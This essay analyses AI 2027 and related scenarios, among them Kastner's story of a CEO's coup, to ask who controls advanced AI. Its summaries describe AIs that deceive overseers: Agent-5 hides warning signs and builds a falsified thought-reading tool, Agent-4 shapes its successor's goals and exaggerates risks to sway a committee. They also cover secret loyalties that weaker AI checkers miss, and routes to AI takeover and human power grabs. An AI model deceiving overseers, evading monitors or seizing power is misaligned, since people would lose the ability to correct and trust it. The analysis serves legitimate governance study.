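# What AI scenarios such as AI 2027 imply about who will control advanced AI

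## What AI scenarios are and how control appears in them

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future in which AI systems grow far more capable than they are now. It describes what companies, governments and officials do, under real or invented names. The best-known example, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is about an invented American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI able to do its own research. In one of its two endings, AIs with goals of their own take over. In the other, people keep command of the AIs, and a heading near the end reads "So who rules the future?" The short answer is a committee of company leaders and government officials, which might later give up its power or keep it for good.

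Most of AI 2027 is about computing power, research speed and training methods, but it ends up at the question of who controls AI. A forecaster who takes the technology far enough can hardly avoid that question. Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, from physics to political strategy. If companies, ministries and armies come to rely on huge numbers of copies of such a system, what those copies try to do will determine much of what happens to everyone else.

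An AI is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it has others. If a superintelligent AI is misaligned, AIs may well rule the future. An aligned AI does what its developers intended, which usually includes obeying someone. In the words of AI 2027, "it will follow human orders—but which humans?" The story also raises the possibility of an AI that obeys the law before any person, or one that weighs everyone's interests equally. But someone still has to write that instruction, and someone has to approve changes to it, so the question of which humans are in control remains open.

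Developers already write such instructions down. In AI 2027 the document is called the Spec, short for model specification. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out in the scenario's notes that OpenAI uses that word for its own document, while Anthropic has a "Constitution". OpenBrain's first Spec combines a few vague goals, like helping the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. The company trains its AI to memorise the document and reason about it. It cannot look inside the finished system to confirm that the training worked, so it infers whether it did from how the AI behaves.

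This gap leaves room for a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or small group while appearing to serve the official users. A few executives and security staff could plant one in an AI and have that AI build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until copies run everywhere. In the ending where people stay in command, some of OpenBrain's new leaders consider doing this, but none of them do, partly because the company has by then gone back to models that reason in readable English, which makes a hidden loyalty harder to disguise.

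### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Five people wrote AI 2027 for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the others' material to make it more engaging. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, a news report of July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the team's later work, said that millions of people had read it.

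AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present day. The first period ran to the middle of 2025, and each later one described what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. The draft was then scrapped and the process repeated, "many times" according to the print edition. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act as companies, governments and AIs and see where events lead. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

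This work supports some parts of the story better than others. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. AI 2027 says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterward, because from 2027 on the AIs speed up AI research and the trends change. By October 2027, the story depends on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The committee takes charge of OpenBrain in that same month, so nearly everything in AI 2027 about who ends up in command belongs to the least certain part of the forecast.

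They went on anyway because they think much of the project's value would have been lost if they had stopped at declaring that a sufficiently clever system would find some way to win. To run the exercises and write the scenario, they had to decide who sits on the committee, what it votes on and who can read the logs, and a reader can at least disagree with those decisions.

### Predictions, explorations and recommendations

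Scenarios look similar, with dates, characters and turning points, but their authors can have different purposes. Some authors predict what will happen, while others explore one possibility without claiming that it is likely, or describe what they would like people to do. When a scenario puts a committee or president in control of AI, that may therefore be a prediction, a possibility or a recommendation.

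AI 2027 presents itself as a prediction: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say they are emphatically not doing this and hope the story does not come true. When the scenario was published, the year in its title was the authors' single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

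The team first wrote the ending in which misaligned AIs take over, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then went back to the decision point in October 2027 and looked for the most likely route to an outcome in which humans remain in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. The second ending is therefore a conditional forecast. If humans do keep control of superintelligent AI, the team's best guess is that something like this committee will hold it. They don't claim that humans probably will keep control, and they call the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. They also don't offer the ending as advice, since they reject many of the choices that the characters make in both endings.

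An exploratory scenario carries a weaker claim. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, picked the scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* partly for plausibility and partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking starting points for policy planning. A government can test a draft policy against each future to see where it fails. For that purpose an unlikely future can be as useful as a likely one, and it would be a mistake to treat how often some actor prevails across the set as a probability.

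Some scenarios are recommendations written as stories. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, with power spread across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Because Plan A is a recommendation and not a forecast, its hopeful outcome doesn't mean the team had become far more optimistic since 2025. In the same Axios report, Larsen said that we are currently on track for a "really scary status quo".

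### Two earlier stories

Some scenarios from before 2025 put people in control of powerful AI. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with the story of the Omega Team, a small group inside a company who secretly build a very capable AI, use it to make money, move into media and politics, and end up running the world. Governments remain in place, but the Omegas hold power because the AI works for them and almost nobody else knows it exists.

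*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), Kokotajlo's first scenario, has many more actors and no single winner. AI companies and political factions use language models to censor and persuade, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories under the Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. The power in this scenario is over what people read and believe. Nobody controls a superintelligence, because the story stops before one exists. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to the end but "chickened out", as he admitted in an introduction to the later scenario, AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues).

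Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 using the method he later used for AI 2027. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year. He argued at the time that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has in mind, whereas real events run forwards and aren't arranged to prove a point. By that standard, the takeover ending of AI 2027 follows the method more closely than the committee ending, which was partly written backwards from a roughly known outcome.

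The 2021 story has now reached its final year, and its predictions about technology have proved remarkably accurate. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, lists some errors in timing. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected. The prediction of four territories did less well. When Collier reviewed the old predictions with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda. He had seen technology companies influence public debate in 2021 and assumed they would keep doing so with better tools. Instead, the practice became uncool, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies changed political sides. Kokotajlo also said he is very uncertain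 how much AI propaganda there is, since the people who run it don't publish their results.

One story by one author is weak evidence, and he did foresee the chip conflict between two governments. Still, he was better at predicting what the next model could do than who would use it to rule whom. So the part of his record that people cite in favour of AI 2027 is mostly about technology, and it gives less support to the scenario's political predictions.

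### Formal authority and effective control

In AI scenarios, "who rules?" can mean who has formal authority or who has effective control, and the answers often differ. Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to give an AI project orders. Effective control is the ability to get the most capable AI systems to do what one wants, regardless of the law.

The owner of a small firm has the right to decide what goes on its website, but an employee has just changed the password and is the only person who knows it. The owner still has formal authority over the website, while the employee has effective control. The owner can fire the employee and go to court, and will probably win, but until then the employee decides what the website shows.

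In a dispute over a website, the court eventually prevails because the police will enforce its order. AI could remove that means of enforcement. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one route to a coup in which AI-directed drones and robots become stronger than the human army, after which it matters little what human soldiers are willing to fight for. Whoever commands the AIs would then control the force needed to carry out a court's order. This is why AI 2027 lists among its main takeaways that an actor with total control over superintelligent AIs could seize total power.

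People can also turn one kind of power into the other. Suppose the Spec tells the AI to obey the company's chief executive. This gives him formal authority, which a board or a government could take away. But while he has it, he could order the AI to make the next generation secretly and wholeheartedly obedient to him personally. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably not be illegal, so an AI that reliably follows the law might go along with it. The chief executive could then keep control of the AIs even after losing his job.

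A reader can bring this out in any scenario, whatever its kind, with five questions.

1. Who has formal authority? The places to look are laws, contracts, job titles and the wording of the Spec. In AI 2027 the government gets its seats on the committee by amending a defence contract.

2. Who has effective control? It helps to ask who can retrain the AI, who holds the files that contain it and who can see what it is doing. The honest answer may be that no human does, even if several humans believe they do.

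3. Who can block them? A leader who needs other people's votes, or who fears a whistleblower, has less power than one who doesn't. AI 2027 treats the President and his officials as basically the only people able to stop OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too far out of the loop. Employees do manage it once, when their protests make the White House drop the idea of replacing the chief executive.

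4. Who appears but cannot affect events? Britain has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company counts only outside release as deployment, so London learns nothing about the models it keeps in-house. Later on, the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily", and that is all they do.

5. Who is absent? This is the easiest question to forget, because nothing on the page prompts it. A company's board of directors normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, yet in the main story of AI 2027, before the endings divide, OpenBrain's board comes up once, in a comparison, and decides nothing. The authors give their reasons for setting Congress aside. For the board they offer none, and a reader can't tell whether they judged it powerless or simply had no use for it in the plot.

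## AI 2027: control by a committee of company and government leaders

In AI 2027, command of the company OpenBrain moves during 2027 from its executives to a joint committee with the government. Depending on one vote, it then passes either to the AIs or to a larger version of the same committee. OpenBrain's board makes no decisions in the scenario. At several points, the people entitled to give orders are no longer the ones who can make the AIs obey.

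### Who knows about the best model

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's research on AI algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain says it is withholding the model because of this danger, although it also wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research. So only a small group, called the silo, knows what the model can do.

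AI 2027 lists in a note who is in the silo. OpenBrain has 200 people there: 140 who make the models more capable, 25 who handle security and monitoring, 15 who prepare for dangerous capabilities, 10 who work on alignment and 10 executives. The government has 50: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. The silo also includes several Chinese spies. All 50 officials work for the executive branch, so Congress has no one in the silo and is less informed than the people who are in it.

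In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February because the White House could stop the company and might find out about the model anyway. The White House can also do OpenBrain favours, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. Officials want Agent-2's hacking skills. Someone suggests nationalising the company, and a staffer includes that option in a memo to the President. He defers to his advisers from the tech industry, who tell him it would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

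That contract dates from late 2026, and an amendment to it later creates the Oversight Committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that they're not at all confident this is the most likely way to finance such a partnership, and that they chose a specific arrangement to make the story concrete. The committee's legal basis is therefore an illustration, and showing that this type of contract couldn't support such a body would refute little of the scenario.

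The government then gains more control over OpenBrain through security measures. After China steals Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In May, the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain uses this requirement to sideline or fire some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people sympathetic to AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. By August, the government is wiretapping employees. These measures catch the last spy, but they also remove some of the people most likely to warn the public.

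In July, rival American companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because the President is already on OpenBrain's side.

### Ten votes in October

In September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies run at 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 exercises significant control over the company's daily operations and handles its cybersecurity. AI 2027 compares the humans' relationship to the AIs at this point to the board of directors' relationship to OpenBrain. Like the board, the humans can presumably still overrule those below them but can barely follow what the AIs are doing.

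Agent-4 is misaligned, and some of the evidence reaches the safety team. Researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. White House officials fear misalignment and job losses, but also that a private company has become too powerful and may have different aims from the United States.

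In AI 2027, the White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee made up of OpenBrain's leadership and several government employees. The government seats go to the executive branch, although Congress had been the one asking questions. The chief executive keeps his job because employees protest, and the White House tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but now has proper oversight.

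The chief executive still has influence. When worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, he pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

The two endings of AI 2027 diverge when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, while in the slowdown ending public pressure and the members' own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both, two members switching sides could be enough to change the outcome from human extinction to an age of plenty. A single switch would produce a tie, and the scenario doesn't say how the committee would resolve one.

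AI 2027 probably uses matching scores to show that the decision could go either way. It doesn't say how many of the ten members work for the government or how each member votes, so the vote doesn't show whether officials or executives are more likely to be cautious. The summary page does say that both the company's leaders and the senior defence officials stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

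### The race ending: people keep their titles

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes, including a change to the Spec and a bit of retraining. These remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4's main task is to prepare its successor, Agent-5, which should follow the Spec. Agent-4 instead designs it around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The committee can still give orders to OpenBrain, but the company's best AI, Agent-5, now works for Agent-4.

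The humans' one remaining real power is that they could probably shut Agent-5 down, so it avoids giving them a reason to. It uses the company's emails and Slack messages to work out which evidence would make the committee stop and which would make it more trusting, then hides the former and produces plenty of the latter. For example, it builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case, then falsely shows that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The company's staff can read all of the code but can't understand it, and they leave most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is three generations behind. The committee is delighted with the results and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

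By December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day, and Agent-5 trades favours between them. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would make sense without mind control, even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials already want to believe that the AI is safe. AI 2027 describes this month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

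Human leaders lose control without anyone resigning or cancelling an election. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It also makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which the two governments mistake for a peace agreement, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces both AIs. By late 2029 leaders and managers only appear to be in charge. In 2030 Consensus-1 asks for and gets permission to build in areas where humans live. A few months later it kills everyone with biological weapons and drones.

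This ending warns that people looking for a coup could miss a loss of control, because humans keep formal authority almost to the last day. The scenario is weakest on detection, since it depends on the AIs hiding their goals from people who have already had one serious scare. AI 2027 concedes uncertainty about how hard a real company would look. But it considers it very plausible that a real company wouldn't even have caught Agent-4 in September, which implies that the leak and the close vote were already lucky.

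A footnote to this ending in AI 2027 compares the AIs with the Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis worried that a future generation would have the technical means to decide what all later people would be like. He called its members Conditioners, "who really can cut out all posterity in what shape they please." In the race ending, the Conditioners are the Agent-4 copies and their counterparts in China. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 its goal, and Agent-5 passes it on to Consensus-1, so the AI that takes over in 2030 carries out decisions made in late 2027.

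The footnote ends by saying that in the other ending, "the Conditioners are instead the Oversight Committee." That puts the committee in the same position as the AI whose successor kills everyone, though AI 2027 isn't claiming that the two have equally bad intentions. Whoever sets the goals of the first AI that can reliably pass its goals on to its successors also sets the goals of every AI that follows, and the rest of humanity has to hope that they chose well.

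### The slowdown ending: six companies under one committee

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 is safer, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The Chinese company DeepCent is catching up, so the President looks for another way to protect the American lead.

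The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The White House had drawn up a plan in August to take datacentres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. In November the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five leading competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The United States as a whole has about 70%, but the rest is in small clusters, doing critical work, or too hard to secure.

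This works only because the five companies cooperate. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the chief executives resisted, it would be a huge political and legal nightmare. So the President negotiates a deal in which the companies' leaders don't sue and accept token payments for their computers. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new structure that balances chief executives against government officials, with the President overseeing it. The Act gives the President formal authority to do this, but the deal makes it happen quickly.

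If one company had a stubborn owner and good lawyers, a second American project could remain outside the committee. AI 2027 argues that the owners would settle because they want to preserve their power and don't trust OpenBrain's safety record. That seems reasonable for some of them, but the story needs all five to settle within weeks. The leaders who have thought least about superintelligence also don't get what they bargained for, because their titles will matter much less a few months later.

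### Tempted by power

The new leaders soon notice how much power they have. The Spec is vague about whose orders the AIs should follow, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. The President has an obvious reason to want this changed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how company and government leaders might each justify a coup to themselves. An executive thinks that if he waits, the President may order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, so it would be better to act first and work out the rest later. The President thinks he should reassert democratic authority with an executive order, because nobody voted for the company's chief executive. Neither thinks of himself as taking over the world. Each can cite the threat from the other as his reason for acting, and each will see any precaution the other takes as the start of a coup.

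These worries predate the scenario. AI 2027 cites an email from Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever wrote that part of OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

A box in AI 2027 explains how a power grab could happen, either through a coup by military robots or through ordinary politics. In the political route, an executive starts by replacing his subordinates with loyal AIs. Where the law requires a human, he picks the most loyal one he can find and tells them to follow the AI's instructions. A President could do this to the entire executive branch. He could also use superhuman political advice while denying it to his rivals, or let them have an adviser that secretly works for him. The country might still hold elections,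 with the AIs either faking the results or shaping public opinion so well that they don't need to. Once he has won, he can also replace the human allies who helped him.

The President might gain control of the military AIs without making them secretly loyal to him, by arguing openly that they should answer to him as commander-in-chief. If their developers have trained them rigorously to obey orders but only weakly to follow the law, they may carry out any order that isn't flagrantly illegal. An ambitious President could then invent an excuse to make a coup look less illegal.

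Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think a power grab is inevitable. Developers could train AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future AIs. In a genuine constitutional crisis, military AIs could leave the matter to human soldiers. Leaders could also share some capabilities widely, and allow the most dangerous ones only while many people are watching. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect some powerful people to resist these measures, and they don't know who would win.

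In AI 2027, no leader tries to take control of the AIs outside the official structure, mostly for practical reasons. Some of the leaders aren't sociopaths. The others are, but they fear that their allies would back out or that the AIs would betray them. They would also have to deceive the alignment team, whose work is keeping them alive. So they accept the official structure for now and wait for a better opportunity.

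### The rewritten chain of command

The committee makes that structure official. It now has five to ten tech executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, so it has between 10 and 20 members. It rewrites the Spec so that some orders count for more than others:

1. Orders that the committee has formally approved come first.
2. Orders from individual project leaders come next.
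3. Orders from anyone else in the project come last.

The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. The AIs also shouldn't help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs, so a chief executive can't simply order them to build a personally loyal successor. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard for one member to get superintelligent help in plotting against another.

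The rules protect committee members from each other quite well but do little for anyone else. The members notice this and, with the help of a later model, Safer-3, discuss whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" includes people outside America, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself. They mostly leave these questions unanswered because they have more pressing matters.

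The President's position is also unclear, because AI 2027 never shows him and the committee giving conflicting orders. He is a member of the committee, but he also oversees the leadership structure. In February 2028 he chooses to try to defeat China instead of making a deal, after consulting his advisers and the committee. "Consulting" suggests that the decision is his. If he can overrule the committee, it is closer to a very well-informed cabinet than to a joint government of executives and officials. If he can't, the elected head of state has one vote among as many as 20, and the AIs will put the others' orders above his.

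Committee control also depends on the AIs doing what the Spec says. In the slowdown ending, the first superintelligence, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028, and alignment researchers can't keep up with it. They have a convincing case that it is safe, but AIs wrote most of that case. The committee in the race ending also has convincing evidence that its AI is safe. AI 2027 tells readers that only the slowdown committee is in command. The members have less information than readers do, although those in the slowdown ending at least have a history of earlier models whose reasoning people could read.

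### The 2028 election

The first test of the committee's restraint is a presidential election in which the Vice President is running. Safer-3 could be the world's greatest campaign adviser, but the committee members don't all support the same candidate, and the shared logs prevent anyone from using it secretly. Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want. Others reply that the opposing candidates should get help too, by the same argument.

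The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access. Some members do this out of idealism, but they also face an implicit threat that somebody will blow the whistle. The committee expects that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if they learned that it was deciding who wins. These groups don't control the AIs, but they still influence the committee because its members want to avoid an open fight with them. This outcome is the best evidence in the story that dividing power within the committee can help people outside it.

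Equal access still leaves the contest quite unequal, though AI 2027 calls the election "mostly fair". In May the President announces that superhuman AI exists, and the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. This presumably helps the Vice President more than his opponent, because he belongs to the administration that pushed AI forward. He trails badly in March but leads by five points in September, after the government has released more information and made peace with China.

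People at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent wants Congress, not an unelected committee, to control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins easily in November.

Life then gets much better for most people. The economy booms, and poverty disappears even in poor countries. Nearly everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone that tries to answer honestly, except on certain topics. The government uses its surveillance system mostly against real crime. Even the richest businessmen will always rank below the few people who control the AIs.

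### So who rules the future?

The committee has the hard power, meaning the ability to get its way by force, but it doesn't interfere much with democratic politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this arrangement can't last, and that the committee will eventually have to give up its power or use the AIs to keep it. AI is so cheap that ordinary people should be able to use it to investigate who runs their country. They would find out about the committee and demand that it hand its power to democratic institutions. The committee could stop them by allowing only AIs that conceal the truth, but AI 2027 would count that as subverting democracy.

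In the first outcome, some committee members would prefer power to be widely shared, and they tell the press or Congress if other members plot against democracy. Congress demands control of the AIs, and more committee members give way because they don't want to defend the less democratic side in public. Control spreads to Congress and perhaps eventually to the public. AI 2027 treats even the spread to Congress as progress, since a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. If some legislators then try to seize power, others may be able to delay them until the next election.

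In the second outcome, the committee keeps control, perhaps after some members have purged others. Some powerful people have no moral qualms about keeping power this way. Others have done illegal or unethical things while gaining power and fear that superintelligent investigators would expose them if power were shared more widely. The AI could also make keeping control very easy by offering a plan that is almost certain to work, involves no violence and leaves democracy intact on the surface. The committee could probably hold on to power indefinitely.

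AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible but doesn't give odds. Safer-4 could foresee all of this, so the main power struggle most likely happened in 2028, and by 2030 every committee member probably knows whether they have a stable grip on power. That leaves the public very little time. The struggle may already be over by September 2028, when voters are still asking the Vice President who controls the AIs.

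### Would a split committee give power back to Congress?

The hopeful outcome depends heavily on a disagreement within the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that Congress could do little if all the AIs deployed throughout the government, industry and the military opposed it. But they argue that if the committee is split, the AIs won't work for just one side, so Congress could have real influence. Whether this follows depends on what the AIs do when the people in charge of them disagree.

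If the committee decides by majority, as it did in October 2027, six members who want to keep power can issue a formal committee order over the objections of four who want to hand it to Congress. Under the new Spec, that order outranks anything the four say individually, so all the AIs would work for the six.

The Spec requires the full committee to sign off on changes to it, which may mean that every member has a veto. In that case, a single member who favored democracy could block a change that made the committee's rule permanent. But putting Congress at the top of the chain of command would also require changing the Spec, so a single member who wanted to keep power could block that too. A deadlock would leave the existing rules in place, under which the committee is in charge.

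The split also has to last. AI 2027 mentions that members who object could be purged, overruled or won over with smaller concessions. Small concessions might be enough for everyone except members who really care about democracy. The committee has at most 20 members and Congress has 535, so a member who wants more influence can get more of it from a private deal than from sharing power with Congress.

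A whistleblower could inform Congress, but Congress would still be slow and divided. Safer-4's copies work at 40 times human speed, so if Congress takes a week to arrange a hearing, each copy gets the equivalent of 40 weeks to prepare for it. Many legislators also defer to the President, who is on the committee.

In AI 2027, a whistleblower goes to the press in October 2027, and furious legislators issue subpoenas. The White House responds by creating a committee. In the slowdown ending, public anger persuades some committee members to vote for caution, but it doesn't give Congress any control over the AIs.

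The argument is stronger if the AIs are trained to stand aside in a constitutional crisis, which is one of the safeguards in the box on power grabs. A split committee then couldn't use them against Congress. Soldiers, civil servants and judges would matter again, and Congress knows how to deal with them. Any committee member could also use the logs to show Congress exactly what the others had asked the AIs to do. But the training would restrain a united committee too, unless its members had already removed it. Most of the protection would therefore come from what the AIs refuse to do, and the split would help mainly by stopping the committee from changing that.

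A split in the committee makes it possible for control to return to Congress, and the election shows that fear of exposure can restrain the committee's members. It's much less clear that a split makes this outcome likely. In AI 2027, the AIs have instructions not to help with unapproved changes to their successors' goals. The scenario doesn't mention an instruction to refuse approved committee orders that would subvert democracy, and the hopeful outcome probably needs one.

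### What the authors think of the committee

Kokotajlo and colleagues openly label this ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover" on the summary page of AI 2027. They write that the superintelligence is aligned to senior company and government officials, which gives these officials power over the fate of humanity, and that the committee "thankfully" uses this power in a way that is largely good for the world. Although the committee allows an election and might still give up its power, the label makes sense if a takeover means gaining effective control, whatever the new rulers then do with it.

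The same team repeated this judgement in October 2025. In an aside, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls the extreme consolidation of power in the committee "a less-than-desirable component of that ending", though its own scenario is about one man doing what nobody on the committee dared to do. This is mild criticism of an arrangement that lets a dozen or so people decide everyone's future, but it shows that the team doesn't consider the committee good government.

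Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, also objected to the ending, arguing that it needs optimistic miracles to turn out as well as it does. Several events could count as such miracles. The safety team catches an AI that could very plausibly have escaped detection. Researchers get from a misaligned Safer-1 to an aligned Safer-2 in about two months. Five rival companies give up their projects without a lawsuit, and none of the people who fantasise about ruling the world tries to do it.

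The authors reply that the ending is their best guess about how humanity could muddle through, with help from luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and not a plan. They do endorse slowing down over racing. They also criticize the AI companies, many of which, including OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to them to be aiming for something like this ending. They would like the companies to publish even a ten-page scenario of what success looks like.

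This is a fair answer to anyone who thought AI 2027 was recommending the committee, but it doesn't settle whether the committee is a good forecast. That depends partly on which miracles Harms's objection covers. The forecast applies only if humans keep control, which would itself take some luck with alignment, so relying on a lucky alignment breakthrough doesn't count against it. Relying on political luck does, because if alignment works but one of the five companies refuses to merge, or one executive doesn't lose his nerve, humans would still be in control, but not through the committee.

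## Scenarios in which a company's chief executive takes control

In the AI Futures Project's companion story of October 2025, a chief executive attempts the coup that some leaders in AI 2027 only consider. Alex Kastner wrote it during a training programme for AI safety researchers and drew heavily on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. The story reuses OpenBrain, its models and the dates from AI 2027, mainly to be concrete.

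The chief executive is arguably the individual most likely to take control because of his position. Once AIs do most of the company's research, he can give orders to a huge workforce whose agreement he doesn't need. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers, officials and police, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan, but the chief executive needs very few people. He also gets the best AI before anyone outside the company, while most politicians still think of it as an ordinary technology. A president has far more formal authority, but he has to find out what the AI can do before he can try to control it, and much of what he hears comes from the company. If AIs that serve the chief executive then build their own successors, a few weeks without supervision could be enough to make his control permanent.

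### Four assumptions

Kastner says openly what has to be true for the story to work:

1. Alignment works, so AIs end up with the goals their developers intend.
2. AI loyalties are hard to check, so nobody notices a coup in progress. Either the tests aren't good enough, or the company never runs tests that would have worked.
3. One company and one country have a commanding lead. If several developers were close together, a single group would find it harder to act against the government and everyone else.
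4. The chief executive wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

Kastner leaves readers to decide how dubious the last assumption is. The chief executive in the story starts out with good intentions, having founded OpenBrain to cure cancer and fix climate change. By July 2027 he expects the government to panic and perhaps nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use its AIs for political ends. He thinks he can't let the government push him aside, both because he wants a good future for humanity and because he likes being in charge.

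### The coup and the committee

In August 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive orders an AI to make the company's models secretly loyal to him. This AI never refuses his orders. He hasn't decided whether to use the models' loyalty, but he wants to have it before the government steps in. A few compliant employees help without knowing what they are helping with. Everyone else believes the next model, Agent-4, follows the Spec.

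The government steps in soon afterwards. An adviser tells the President that private companies shouldn't control superhuman AI hackers, just as they aren't allowed to control nuclear weapons. The President signs an executive order creating an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, who decide by vote and report to him. The chief executive keeps a seat but loses his special access. This greatly reduces his formal power, but Agent-4 already works for him, and so does Agent-5, which Agent-4 builds. When some committee members consider taking more power for themselves, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks until they drop the idea.

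In early 2028 the committee and Agent-5 persuade the government to merge the American AI projects under OpenBrain. The heads of the other companies think they now share power. Many of them distrust OpenBrain's chief executive, and they get permission to have their own AIs examine Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. Those AIs are weaker than Agent-5 and find nothing. The rivals remain suspicious, but officials attribute this to envy, and they are partly right.

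Agent-5 then advises almost everyone with ambitions, but gives the chief executive and his allies slightly better advice. He becomes hugely popular. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to him. Kastner compares him to a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept the throne. China's diplomats negotiate with him first. Then Xi and the American president meet, shake hands and commit to what he has already chosen.

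By this point he could probably stage a military coup, but he doesn't need to. An earlier draft of the story ended with one. Kastner changed the ending after deciding that an AI able to defeat the human army could probably find a less heavy-handed way to take power.

Most people in the story live well, with peace, new medicines and plenty of everything. Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could go much worse, with brainwashing, a harsher police state or even genocide. Congress and the presidency may survive far into the future without real power, or the chief executive may get tired of pretending that they govern and take formal office himself.

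### Why this committee has no effective control

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee commands the AIs. In Kastner's story, a committee with similar members has only formal authority, because the story assumes that nobody can check whom an AI is loyal to.

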